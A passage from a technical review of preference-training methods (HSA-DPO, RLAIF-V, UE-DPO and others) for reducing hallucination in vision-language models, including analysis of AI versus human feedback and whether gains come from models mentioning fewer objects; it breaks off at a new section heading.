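On some tests, SymMPO's symmetric pairs mattered less than its anchor. Removing the pairs raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 42.7% to 50.0% and lowered AMBER accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing the anchor raised the rate to 59.4% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Keeping the probability of the better response high seems to matter at least as much as the choice of images. Symmetric pairs also take more work to build, because each requires finding a similar photograph and writing an accurate response for it, especially if people have to write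 the responses.

### Loosening the reference model's hold

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, try to address both unlikely corrections and neglect of the image. They argue that methods such as TPO, which give more weight to words that already depend strongly on the image, reinforce what the model can already recognize and neglect what it misses.

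UE-DPO first blurs the image and records the word the model predicts. It then checks whether the model, when given the clear image, still scores that word above the one in the better response. If the model predicts "red" from the blurred photograph and still scores "red" above "grey" when the photograph is clear, it probably isn't using the visible colour. Training then raises the score of "grey" more strongly, provided that blurring had little effect on that score. In the worse response, UE-DPO reduces the penalty on some words that do depend on the image, so that training doesn't discourage accurate details along with the errors.

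The extra pressure comes from a factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the word's log-probability under the trained model, but not under the reference model. In the formula for the best compromise, this replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/\lambda}$. If the reference model gives "red" odds of 60 to 1 over "grey", setting $\lambda=1.5$ for both words reduces its contribution to the odds to about 15 to 1. The factor also weakens the effect of the reward, so the benefit should be greatest for good words that had very low probability under the reference model.

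This targets the words Yang and colleagues worry about, without a separate round of fine-tuning. But if the image encoder doesn't capture the colour, extra pressure may only teach the model to guess "grey".

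## Corrections written by AI models

Most methods that followed RLHF-V train on corrections or rankings from AI models. OPA-DPO's corrections, for example, came from GPT-4V. AI feedback costs less than human feedback, and researchers can collect it again whenever the model changes.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, estimated that 16,000 preference pairs would cost $4,800 with human annotators, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $600 with their own method, HSA-DPO. The human estimate assumes 20 seconds or more of work per pair at 30 cents a pair, the price Sun and colleagues paid for a ranking. Checking a detailed description against a photograph and rewriting it takes longer than 20 seconds. At five minutes each, 16,000 corrections would take more than 1,300 hours, so replacing human annotators probably saves more than they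 estimated.

Human corrections also go out of date. The supplement to *RLAIF-V* (2025), which describes another automatic method, lists the models whose responses appear in the published RLHF-V data. Muffin generated 38.7% of them, the first version of LLaVA generated 28.8%, and the rest came from three other models. None came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, on which researchers tested many later methods. If the published set has about 5,000 pairs, only about 2,000 of them correct Muffin's errors. That may be one reason Muffin gained so little from the larger set in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

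Writing a correction requires noticing the error, identifying what the image shows and leaving the accurate parts unchanged. An AI corrector, like a reward model, may make the same visual errors as the model it is meant to improve.

### HSA-DPO

HSA-DPO uses expensive models to label a fairly small set of responses, then trains an open model to label responses too. The model being improved first describes photographs from Visual Genome and answers reasoning questions about other images. GPT-4 then labels the descriptions sentence by sentence, using Visual Genome's annotations of objects, attributes and positions. GPT-4V labels the reasoning answers.

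Each wrong sentence gets a label with the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), a reason and a severity score from 1 to 3. A minor error (1) concerns a detail that hardly affects the scene. A moderate error (2) is noticeable, but the reader still understands the scene. A major error (3) changes the reader's understanding of the scene, as an invented person might.

The detector is InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open vision-language model fine-tuned to write these labels. It then examines new responses, and LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrites them using its findings. If the detector identifies the woman's coat as grey, not red, LLaVA changes the word. The two versions form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

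Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on segments of text that they had labelled by hand.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy in naming the type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, with two examples | 59.7% | 98.7% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, with two examples | 55.5% | 100% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained detector | 87.8% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 74.3% |

Precision is the share of flagged segments that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong segments that the model flags. GPT-4V flagged nearly all the wrong segments but also most of the accurate ones. The trained detector was much better at distinguishing wrong segments from accurate ones. On another benchmark, MHaluBench, it classified 86.9% of segments correctly, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4V using visual tools.

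A recall of 88.8% leaves many errors in the corrected text. If a response has three errors and the detector finds each one independently, it will miss at least one about 30% of the time. A missed error usually stays in both versions of the response, so it does little harm. False alarms are worse, because the rewriter may replace a true statement with a false one, which training then rewards.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the detector's flags as models improve. The scores in the table imply that about 54% of the test segments were wrong and that the detector flagged about 14% of the accurate ones. If only a fifth of the segments were wrong and the detector's accuracy on both wrong and accurate segments stayed the same, about 40% of its flags would be false alarms. Developers who want to correct a newer model therefore need a more precise detector, or at least need to retest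 the old one.

Xiao and colleagues report that HSA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate from 46.3% to 5.3% on Object HalBench and from 36.4% to 13.4% on AMBER. Qwen-VL-Chat's rate fell from 36.0% to 11.0% on Object HalBench and from 31.0% to 19.0% on AMBER. The abstract gives relative reductions of 76.3% and 36.1% for LLaVA-1.5, but the figures in the results table work out to 89% and 63%. The method was less effective at reducing errors about relations and actions, which were rare in the training pairs.

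The detector contributed the most to reducing hallucination. When LLaVA rewrote responses without the detector's findings, training on the resulting pairs lowered the Object HalBench hallucination rate only to 42.1%. LLaVA could edit text well enough but could not find its own mistakes. Replacing the sentence-level labels with coarser feedback from GPT-4V gave a rate of 17.0%.

### Weighting errors by severity

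Plain DPO makes no distinction between an invented person and a coat of the wrong colour. HSA-DPO tries to put more pressure on serious errors by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by its average severity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-S\,h(y_l)]\big),\qquad S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}s_j.$$

As in DPO, $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to $y$. $T$ is the number of sentences in the rejected response, and $s_j$ is the severity of sentence $j$, with accurate sentences scoring 0. Xiao and colleagues average the severities so that long responses don't get higher scores just for having more sentences.

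The average can work against the method's aim. A four-sentence description that invents a person in one sentence has $S=3/4$, while one with a minor slip in every sentence has $S=1$. The loss therefore penalizes the second description more, although the first has the more serious error. Plain DPO is equivalent to $S=1$, so severity weighting also penalizes the invented person less than plain DPO would.

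The weight also affects accurate words. The words before the first edit cancel under plain DPO, but under HSA-DPO they cancel only if $S=1$. When $S$ is below 1, training makes these shared words more likely, which works a little like the anchor in mDPO. When $S$ is above 1, training makes them less likely, even if they are accurate.

Severity weighting added little in practice. LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 6.7% on Object HalBench after plain DPO and 5.3% after HSA-DPO on the same pairs, a difference of about four responses on 300 images. On AMBER, the rates were 15.5% and 13.4%. The average severity of errors as rated by GPT-4V, a measure designed to show the benefit of weighting, was 0.65 with plain DPO and 0.60 with HSA-DPO.

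Alqahtani and colleagues tried another way of using severity. They leave both log-ratios alone and require a larger gap between them when the rejected response has worse errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\lambda\,\frac{S}{3}\right]\right).$$

$S$ is the average over the scored errors only, so accurate sentences don't dilute it, and the shared words cancel as they do in plain DPO. But with the reported settings, $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the most severe errors shift the value inside the sigmoid by only 0.05. This raises the update weight at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.51, so, unsurprisingly, the variant had no consistent advantage over plain DPO in the reported tests.

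### RLAIF-V

*RLAIF-V* (2024) compares a model's own responses instead of rewriting them. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, an open model checks the claims in each one, and DPO trains the first model to prefer responses with fewer rejected claims. Because the responses all come from one model, they differ less in style than responses from different models would, which reduces the shallow bias and wording noise that Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid by using corrections.

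To check a response, a small language model splits it into separate claims, leaving out opinions. It then turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the woman's coat red?" The labeller, an open vision-language model, answers each question from the image. A claim counts as rejected if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".

The two earlier descriptions of the park bench show why this can work even with an unreliable labeller. Suppose response A makes six false claims and four true ones, and response B makes one false claim and five true ones. A labeller that judges 80% of claims correctly will reject an average of 5.6 claims in A and 1.8 in B, so it will usually and correctly choose B. But this only ranks the responses, and it has the same weakness as a human ranking because the preferred response still includes the man who isn't in the photograph.

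Evaluators judged the chosen response to be at least as good as the rejected one in 96.7% of the resulting pairs, so ties counted as agreement. When the researchers scored responses by the share of rejected claims instead of the number, agreement fell to 83.3% and the trained model hallucinated more. Asking the labeller for a single overall score also gave worse pairs than checking each claim.

The training had four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and new responses from the current model. The much larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B labelled LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses, while OmniLMM-12B labelled its own. Collecting the feedback took about 50 hours per model on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 6 to 8 hours for training. Fresh AI feedback therefore takes little human time but a lot of computing.

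On Object HalBench, RLAIF-V lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5 by 80.7% and that of OmniLMM by 76.8%. On MHumanEval, where people evaluate the responses, the 12B model trained with RLAIF-V hallucinated in 35.6% of its 146 responses, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V.

After training, the 12B model hallucinated less but was still not better than GPT-4V overall. The researchers built RefoMB, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's response with GPT-4V's, once for trustworthiness and once for overall quality. On the 261 test prompts, the 12B model had a win rate of 54.8% for trustworthiness but only 25.9% for overall quality. Training had raised both win rates, from 45.4% and 16.5%, so reducing hallucinations did not cause the low overall score.

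Developers have used the method in several versions of MiniCPM-V, a family of small open vision-language models. According to *MiniCPM-V* (2024), MiniCPM-V 2.0 trained on feedback from OmniLMM-12B, and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 trained on feedback from a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, both with ten sampled responses per prompt. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) extends the method to video. The 2025 paper calls this training stage particularly effective for tasks that depend on factual accuracy, but gives no figures for the effect in its description of the stage.

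### A direct comparison with human corrections

RLAIF-V also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human corrections from RLHF-V and, separately, on AI feedback for the same prompts. The hallucination rate in descriptions was 28.5% with the human corrections and 10.1% with the AI feedback. Replacing the preferred responses in the AI-made pairs with the human-corrected ones also gave clearly worse results than AI feedback alone.

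This doesn't show that AI models judge images better than people do, because the AI feedback concerned LLaVA-1.5's own responses, while the human corrections concerned other models' responses. The researchers say that replacing the chosen responses with human ones made the feedback more precise, but they suspect it also introduced superficial differences that the model learned instead. For a fair comparison, people would have to correct LLaVA-1.5's responses.

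The researchers argue that LLaVA-1.5 makes different mistakes from the models in the human data. As evidence, they report that across MMHal-Bench's eight question types, LLaVA-1.5's scores had a correlation of −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with the first LLaVA's. This is weak evidence because, with so few question types, the 95% confidence interval for Muffin's correlation runs from about −0.75 to 0.66.

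AI feedback on OmniLMM's responses transferred to other models, including LLaVA-1.5, and sometimes reduced their hallucinations more than it reduced OmniLMM's. This seems to conflict with the idea that feedback must match a model's own errors, but OmniLMM's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with LLaVA-1.5's, so the two may share more errors. Adding the human corrections to the AI feedback improved the results further, which suggests that people caught something the AI labeller missed.

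### Checking the AI corrections

Alqahtani and colleagues used the two AI judges described earlier to check the AI-corrected pairs released for HSA-DPO. When both judges rejected a pair, the researchers used LLaVA-1.5-7B to try to repair the chosen response based on the judges' comments, then used GPT-4.1-mini to check the repaired version. They ran the whole process with two versions of the judges' prompt.

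| | Written criteria only | Criteria and two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 8,386 | 8,386 |
| Pairs rejected | 568 (6.8%) | 1,254 (15.0%) |
| Repairs checked | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs approved | 244 | 746 |
| Pairs kept after repair | 8,062 | 7,878 |

GPT-4.1-mini approved 70% of the repairs with the two examples in the prompt, compared with 52% without them. The additional rejected pairs may have had smaller problems that were easier to fix. The examples also changed the instructions for the final check, so the two approval rates don't measure quite the same thing.

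No person checked these decisions, so the true error rate of the AI corrections is unknown. It may fall outside the range of 6.8% to 15.0%, because the judges may have rejected good pairs as well as approved bad ones.

Several features of the process make it easy for bad pairs to pass. The judges are prompted to check whether the chosen response is clearly better and reduces the reported hallucination, so a response can pass with some errors left. They also see the detector's original findings, so they may repeat its mistakes. The code requests low-detail images for the OpenAI judges, which could hide small objects. If each of the two judges independently approved 20% of bad pairs, 36% of bad pairs would pass, because one approval is enough.

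A human audit would take fairly little work. If people checked 400 randomly chosen pairs and found errors in 15% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. At five minutes per pair, the audit would take about 33 hours, or about 100 hours with three annotators per pair. The estimate would still depend on how well the annotators find errors, but it would be independent of the models that made and judged the corrections.

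### When the labeller's own errors matter

An unreliable labeller can still improve a model if its errors are random. If it sometimes labels grey objects red and sometimes labels red objects grey, the errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if the labeller reports a dog whenever there is a leash, every such pair trains the model to mention dogs, and collecting more data reinforces the error.

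The RLAIF-V researchers found that even GPT-4V had systematic weaknesses, often misjudging whether objects were present and how many there were. They therefore chose not to use it to judge images for RefoMB and gave the text-only GPT-4 a detailed written description instead. However, they trained their models on labels from smaller open vision-language models. These choices are reasonably consistent, because answering "Is the coat red?" is easier than evaluating a whole response, and a wrong label in training does less damage than a wrong score in a test. The labelling model must still be able to recognise what the question asks about in the image.

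The problem is most obvious when a model labels its own responses. OmniLMM's improvement shows that a model can recognise some of its own errors, perhaps because a direct question makes it focus more on the relevant part of the image. Such a model can learn to make more consistent use of the details its image encoder captures, but it can't learn about details the encoder misses.

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) relies on self-checking and does not retrain the vision-language model. LLaVA-1.5 judges short phrases from its own responses, and a small reward model is trained on those judgments. As LLaVA writes, the reward model scores each phrase, and the program looks for an alternative if the score is too low. The method works phrase by phrase because hallucinations were most common at the start of each phrase.

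The table compares the response-level hallucination rates of this method, PSRD, and the two training methods. Zhang and colleagues measured the rates or collected them from other papers, except for HSA-DPO's Object HalBench rate, which comes from Xiao and colleagues.

| Method | Source of the labels | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 46.3% | 36.4% |
| HSA-DPO | detector trained on GPT-4 and GPT-4V labels | 5.3% | 13.4% |
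| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| PSRD | LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 10.1% | 20.1% |

Training with outside labels gave lower hallucination rates on AMBER, but self-checking did about as well as RLAIF-V on Object HalBench. The comparison with HSA-DPO is uneven because Yang and colleagues list its LLaVA model as the 13B version, while the first row shows the 7B version. Models trained with any of the three methods mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in AMBER's images than the base model did, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from saying less.

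The choice between human and AI feedback depends on what the model gets wrong. If the model can detect a coat's colour but writes "red" because that word is common in its training data, an AI labeller can probably correct it, and can repeat this after every round of training. If both models misread the colour, only a person or a better labeller can correct the error. AI feedback seems the better default for common errors, as long as people check a sample of it. Human corrections are still worth their cost for small text, unusual objects and medical images, where AI labellers are more likely to fail.

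### What people still do

These methods still use human work, though often at an earlier stage. GPT-4's labels for HSA-DPO relied on human annotations from Visual Genome. Xiao and colleagues also labelled one of the detector's two test sets by hand, including the severity of each error.

People also write and check the evaluation material. For each of RefoMB's 120 images, GPT-4V wrote several descriptions and GPT-4 combined them into a draft. Annotators then corrected the draft and added missing details, and at least two graduate students verified the result. Each description went through at least three rounds of changes, and the average length was 706 words. People who reviewed 100 of GPT-4's decisions on each benchmark agreed with 96 on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench.

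Human audits continue to find problems that automatic scores don't show, as in Neuhaus and Hein's 2025 recheck of POPE and Zhou and colleagues' 2026 check of their own test. People also still label errors to test new detectors, as they did for Mickus and colleagues' 2026 dataset.

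## Whether corrected models make fewer errors or fewer claims

A model can lower its hallucination rate by identifying objects more accurately or by mentioning fewer of them. Suppose it names ten objects in a photograph and gets three wrong, mostly small ones in the background. If it stops describing the background, it might name six objects and get one wrong. Its mention-level hallucination rate would fall from 30% to 17%, even though its ability to recognize objects has not improved.

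A drop in coverage alone doesn't show that a corrected model makes fewer errors only because it mentions fewer objects, since it may also be more accurate about the ones it does mention. A more useful test is to compare it with the original model when both mention equally few objects.

### Four models that mention less

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) made this comparison for four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each trained on a different kind of preference pair. RLAIF-V learned from another model's checks of its claims. CHAIR-DPO learned from about 70,000 pairs that a program had ranked by CHAIR score (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, 2025). CSR learned from its own ratings, adjusted by a model that scores how well text matches an image. HA-DPO learned to reject responses with deliberately inserted hallucinations.

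Each model described 500 COCO images in detail, always choosing the most likely next word.

| Model | Mention-level rate | Distinct objects that are wrong | Coverage | F1 | Words | Kinds of object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 78 | 2.1 |
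| CSR | 5.5% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 84 | 2.8 |

The first two columns differ because CHAIR normally counts every mention of an object, so a description that invents a bicycle gets a lower error rate if it names the same real person four times instead of once. More than half of the object mentions in these descriptions were repeats. The second column counts each kind of object once per description, as does the F1 score.

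All four models made fewer errors and covered less of the picture. These figures imply that the original LLaVA named about 2.4 real objects and 0.8 invented ones per description, while RLAIF-V named about 2.0 real objects and 0.2 invented ones. RLAIF-V dropped roughly one real object for every two invented ones it eliminated. CSR did worse, dropping about three real objects for every four invented ones.

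F1, which combines accuracy and coverage, hardly changed. None of the four models had a statistically significant gain on these images or on a second set of 500, and CSR did significantly worse than the original on the second set. RLAIF-V came close on the first set, gaining 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 4.0), so a modest improvement remains possible.

Lee's selection of models partly explains why all four lost coverage. A fifth model, POVID, passed the same technical checks, but Lee left it out of the main study because its coverage did not fall. POVID also gained very little, as its mention-level rate fell by 0.7 points and its response-level rate rose from 47.2% to 58.0%.

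### Stopping the original model early

Objects that a model mentions late in a description are more likely to be wrong, so cutting descriptions short lowers the hallucination rate. Lee used this to work out how much of each model's gain could be achieved by shortening descriptions, without training.

Before each token, a model gives every possible token a score, including the marker that ends the response. Lee added a constant to the marker's score, which makes the model stop sooner. Because the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the text up to the stopping point doesn't change. A program can therefore generate each description once and calculate where any constant would have cut it off.

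Lee raised the constant until the original model's coverage matched that of the trained model. Let $H_0$ be the original model's mention-level rate, $H$ the trained model's rate and $R$ the trained model's coverage. If $S_0(R)$ is the original model's rate when it stops early enough to have coverage $R$, the stopping share is

$$s=1-\frac{S_0(R)-H}{H_0-H}.$$

The denominator is the total gain from training, and the numerator is the part that remains at equal coverage. For RLAIF-V, the total gain is $14.4-3.4=11.0$ points. The original model's rate falls to about 7.7% when its coverage matches RLAIF-V's, so 4.3 points of the gain remain and the stopping share is $1-4.3/11.0=61\%$. Lee chose the constant on half of the images and compared the models on the other half, to avoid fitting it to chance features of the test images.

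| Model | Whole gain, two COCO sets | Gain at equal coverage | Stopping share | Stopping share on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 and 11.9 points | 4.3 and 5.0 points | 61% and 58% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 and 11.8 points | 2.4 and 4.6 points | 77% and 61% | 64% |
| CSR | 8.9 and 9.6 points | 1.3 and 2.5 points | 86% and 74% | 103% |
| HA-DPO | 2.3 and 4.2 points | −1.5 and 1.1 points | 164% and 74% | 115% |

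For the first three models, early stopping alone reproduced between 58% and 86% of the gain on COCO. HA-DPO's gain was so small that the share reproduced by early stopping means little. RLAIF-V did much better on AMBER, where its coverage fell by only 1.8 points and most of its gain remained at equal coverage. CSR had no measurable gain left on AMBER at equal coverage.

Repeating real objects lowers the mention-level rate, so even at equal coverage, repetition may make the trained models look better than they are. RLAIF-V mentioned objects 5.5 times per description, compared with 4.6 times for the shortened original. Repetition doesn't affect the response-level rate, which was still lower for RLAIF-V than for the shortened original (14.8% against 22.4%). It was also lower for CHAIR-DPO (14.0% against 18.6%), but higher for CSR (21.0% against 20.0%).

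The trained models kept writing but named fewer kinds of object, so the stopping share is not evidence that training taught them to stop early. RLAIF-V's descriptions averaged 93 words, while the original model's averaged 52 at the same coverage. Comparing models at the same length would therefore miss most of the effect. When Lee matched the number of words instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of any model's gain.

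Cutting descriptions short is also not always the best way to make the original model say less. Asking LLaVA to describe the image "briefly" gave a mention-level rate of 11.5% on the first COCO set, compared with 13.2% for early stopping at the same coverage. But when Lee used the best of several such methods at each level of coverage, the COCO results barely changed, with shares of 59%, 77% and 90% for the first three models.

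### Whether the models use the picture

If training teaches a model to use the image, it should lower the probability of words for invented objects more than for real ones, and this difference should disappear with the wrong image. Lee tested this by measuring how likely each trained model was to write the object words in the original LLaVA's descriptions, first with the right image and then with another.

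RLAIF-V had become less likely to mention any object, especially an invented one. The log-probability it assigned fell by an average of 2.7 for real objects and 6.9 for invented ones, making real objects about 15 times less likely and invented ones about 1,000 times less likely. With the wrong image, the gap between these two drops shrank from 4.2 to 0.85, so most of RLAIF-V's ability to tell real objects from invented ones depended on the picture.

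The other three models had gaps of about 0.5 or less, and the gaps were no larger with the right image than with the wrong one. This test gave no evidence that anything those models had learned about which objects to avoid came from making better use of the image.

Even RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model on POPE's yes-or-no questions, and it answered "yes" less often. When Lee lowered the original model's rate of "yes" answers to match, the two accuracies were within 0.8 points of each other for every model and split. RLAIF-V's caution seems to have helped in descriptions, where it could leave objects out, but hurt when it had to answer a question about a particular object.

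### Why longer descriptions don't bring the objects back

If the trained models left out objects only because they had learned to stop too soon, making them write more should bring those objects back. Lee tested this by lowering the score of the end marker. The figures below are for the setting that made a model's descriptions longest while fewer than 5% of them reached the 512-token limit.

| Model | Words before and after | Lost coverage recovered, COCO | Lost coverage recovered, AMBER |
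|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 and 98 | 2% | 17% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 and 117 | 9% | 24% |
| CSR | 75 and 90 | 4% | 8% |

Between 94% and 96% of the added object mentions on COCO repeated something the description had already named. In one case, RLAIF-V had already described a bride and groom with a cake, and the extra text was a closing remark about how much they were enjoying it. (Some "repeats" may refer to a second object of the same kind, such as another person.)

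Almost half of the real COCO objects that each of these three models missed appear in the original model's descriptions of the same images, so LLaVA could name many of them before preference training. Some of its mentions may have been lucky guesses, but at least part of the lost coverage comes from which objects the trained models mention rather than which they can recognize.

It is less clear how training changes that choice. RLAIF-V had become less likely to write object words in general. CHAIR-DPO and CSR had not become less likely to name real objects when given the original model's text up to the point where it mentioned them. Perhaps their descriptions diverge from the original model's earlier and never reach the sentence that would have named the object, but Lee's tests don't show this directly.

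HA-DPO, which had lost much less coverage, recovered 58% of the lost coverage on COCO. Recovering all of it made about 61% of the model's descriptions reach the token limit.

### Restoring the lost objects

Since the original model still names many of the missing objects, Lee tried adding them back. Both models describe the image, and a program lists the objects that only the original model mentions. If the original model was confident enough when it first named an object, the program adds a sentence mentioning that object to the trained model's description. If the trained model had left out the handbag by the woman's feet in the park bench example, the program might add "There is also a handbag in the image."

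The method needs no further training, but it doesn't check the added objects against the picture. Lee chose each model's confidence threshold on the first COCO set so that coverage returned to the original level, then used the same thresholds on the second set.

| Model | Coverage before and after | Distinct objects that are wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.1% | 26.9% |
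| RLAIF-V | 66.4% and 79.2% | 8.4% and 21.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% and 79.5% | 7.6% and 25.0% |
| CSR | 64.7% and 79.7% | 12.2% and 25.8% |

All three models came within one point of the original LLaVA's coverage and still made fewer errors, but most of the improvement from training was gone. Between 55% and 59% of the added objects weren't in the image, which is unsurprising given the low thresholds. For CHAIR-DPO, the program added an object if the original model had given the first part of its name a probability of at least 18%. For one image, the original model had hallucinated a parking lot, and restoration correctly added a truck to RLAIF-V's description but also a car and a fire hydrant that weren't there.

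Restoring about half of the lost coverage worked better. RLAIF-V then covered 72.3% of the objects, and 12.1% of the distinct objects it named were wrong, compared with 17.5% for the original model stopped at the same coverage. CHAIR-DPO also did clearly better than the original model stopped early at its halfway point. When the target was the original coverage, only RLAIF-V still had a clear advantage over stopping the original model early.

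### The same pattern without training

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tests six methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. The methods intervene while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Some compare the model's predictions on the original image with those on a distorted one, and others adjust its attention or internal states.

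For LLaVA-NeXT, the response-level hallucination rate and coverage were positively correlated, at 0.73 on COCO and 0.70 on AMBER. Each correlation comes from only seven points, the original model and six modified versions, so the 95% confidence intervals run from slightly below zero to about 0.95. Part of the correlation comes from methods that made the model both mention more and hallucinate more.

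Lower hallucination rates often come with lower coverage, but some methods avoided this trade-off. CAAC lowered LLaVA-NeXT's response-level hallucination rate on COCO from 33.0% to 30.0% without reducing coverage. AFTER slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate on AMBER while raising its coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%.

Some of these methods may do worse than stopping the model's response early. CEI, which modifies the model's internal states, lowered LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate on COCO from 46.6% to 31.0%, with a coverage of 68.6%. In Lee's experiment, stopping the same base model early gave a rate of 22.4% at nearly the same coverage, 67.9%. The two studies used different random samples of COCO images, but the unmodified model scored almost the same in both.

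Fazli and colleagues also tested the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about perception and reasoning. No method improved the average score for more than one of the three models. The researchers did not test preference training, so their results support the general worry about hallucination rates but aren't direct evidence about models trained on corrections.

For newer models, the loss of coverage can be small. *SAVAA* (2026) presents a method that strengthens attention to the image as the model generates text. On AMBER, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's response-level hallucination rate from 59.2% to 51.3%, while coverage fell from 73.6% to 72.1%.

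### What is known about human corrections

None of Lee's four models was trained on the RLHF-V corrections, so the stopping shares may not hold for models that were. A similar effect is plausible, because the corrections remove invented objects without adding missing ones. But the corrections also keep the accurate parts of a response, which should protect coverage better than a preference for a different, shorter response.

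Yu and colleagues did not report RLHF-V's coverage, but they found that GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V. This suggests that GPT-4V described far more of the picture while roughly matching RLHF-V's mention-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench. The comparison doesn't include Muffin, so it can't show whether training on corrections made Muffin say less.

Yu and colleagues' test of objects typical of a scene also does not establish that RLHF-V had learned to avoid overgeneralising, as they suggest. They point out that its rate of hallucinating common objects was only 1.7 percentage points higher in matching scenes than across all images, compared with 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5. But RLHF-V hallucinated these objects much less often everywhere, and the relative increases were nearly the same. Averaged over the four scenes, its rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, an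 increase of about 43%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, or about 42%.

*MCM-DPO* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on coverage, which is more encouraging. It reports results for LLaVA-1.6 before and after plain DPO on the published human corrections. On AMBER, the mention-level hallucination rate fell from 8.3% to 5.9%, while coverage stayed at 61.0%. If coverage doesn't fall, early stopping can't explain any of the gain. The hallucination rates match those Fu and colleagues reported for the same training, so this is probably one experiment reported twice.

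*HSCR* (2025) describes a method that builds new preference pairs from the RLHF-V dataset. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs lowered its response-level hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 25.1% and raised coverage from 51.0% to 55.5%. Preference training can therefore improve both measures at once, although this model wasn't trained on the original human corrections.

It is still unclear whether the corrected Muffin makes fewer errors or just fewer claims. Lee's method could easily test this by stopping the VQAv2-tuned version early, until its coverage matched RLHF-V's. Many papers don't even report coverage. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, trained on the RLHF-V data and used three of AMBER's four scores for descriptions, leaving out coverage.

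### When saying less is right

If a model can't tell whether the thing by the woman's feet is a handbag or a shadow, leaving it out may be better than guessing. Whether a fall in coverage is a fault therefore depends on how likely the omitted objects were to be real, and on how much harm a wrong mention does compared with the good a correct one does.

F1 contains a hidden answer to the second question. If a description mentions $M$ objects, $T$ of them correctly, and the image contains $G$ objects, then $F_1=2T/(M+G)$. Adding an object that has a probability $p$ of being real raises the expected F1 only if

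$$p>\frac{T}{M+G}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The original LLaVA had an F1 of about 0.76 on Lee's second set of images, so the break-even threshold was about 38%. Of the objects that only the original model named, between 38.5% and 41.8% were real, depending on which trained model Lee compared it with. These percentages are close to the threshold, which helps explain why leaving those objects out barely changed F1.

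A reader may want a different threshold. If a wrong mention does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should mention an object only if the probability $p$ that the mention is right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. The threshold is 50% when the harm and the good are equal, and by that standard most of the omitted objects were better left out. It rises to 75% when an error matters three times as much. A blind person who can't check the description of a holiday photo might reasonably prefer a model that strict. *MCM-DPO* also treats excessive detail as a fault in alt text, the short image descriptions that websites provide for screen readers.

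The balance changes when a missed object is dangerous. Someone who asks what is on the pavement ahead would rather hear about a bicycle that isn't there than walk into one the model left out. If missing it is four times as bad as a false warning, the threshold for mentioning an object falls to 20%. The person may also take silence to mean that the way is clear.

Omitting an object because the picture is unclear is useful, but omitting it because the model is often wrong about that kind of object makes descriptions less informative even when the picture is clear. On Lee's image-swapping test, only RLAIF-V showed much sign of the first kind of caution. A model can also mention an object while warning that it may not be there, as in "There may be a handbag by her feet," though a program that only checks for object names would still count this as an error if there is no handbag.

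## Whether the gains carry over to new images, tasks and models

A model that has learned to attend more closely to images should make fewer errors on any picture, whereas one that has only learned which words annotators tend to delete should improve mainly on images and requests like those in its training data. Tests on unfamiliar material help distinguish the two, and they also matter to anyone who wants to use a corrected model for something other than describing everyday photographs.

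### New prompts

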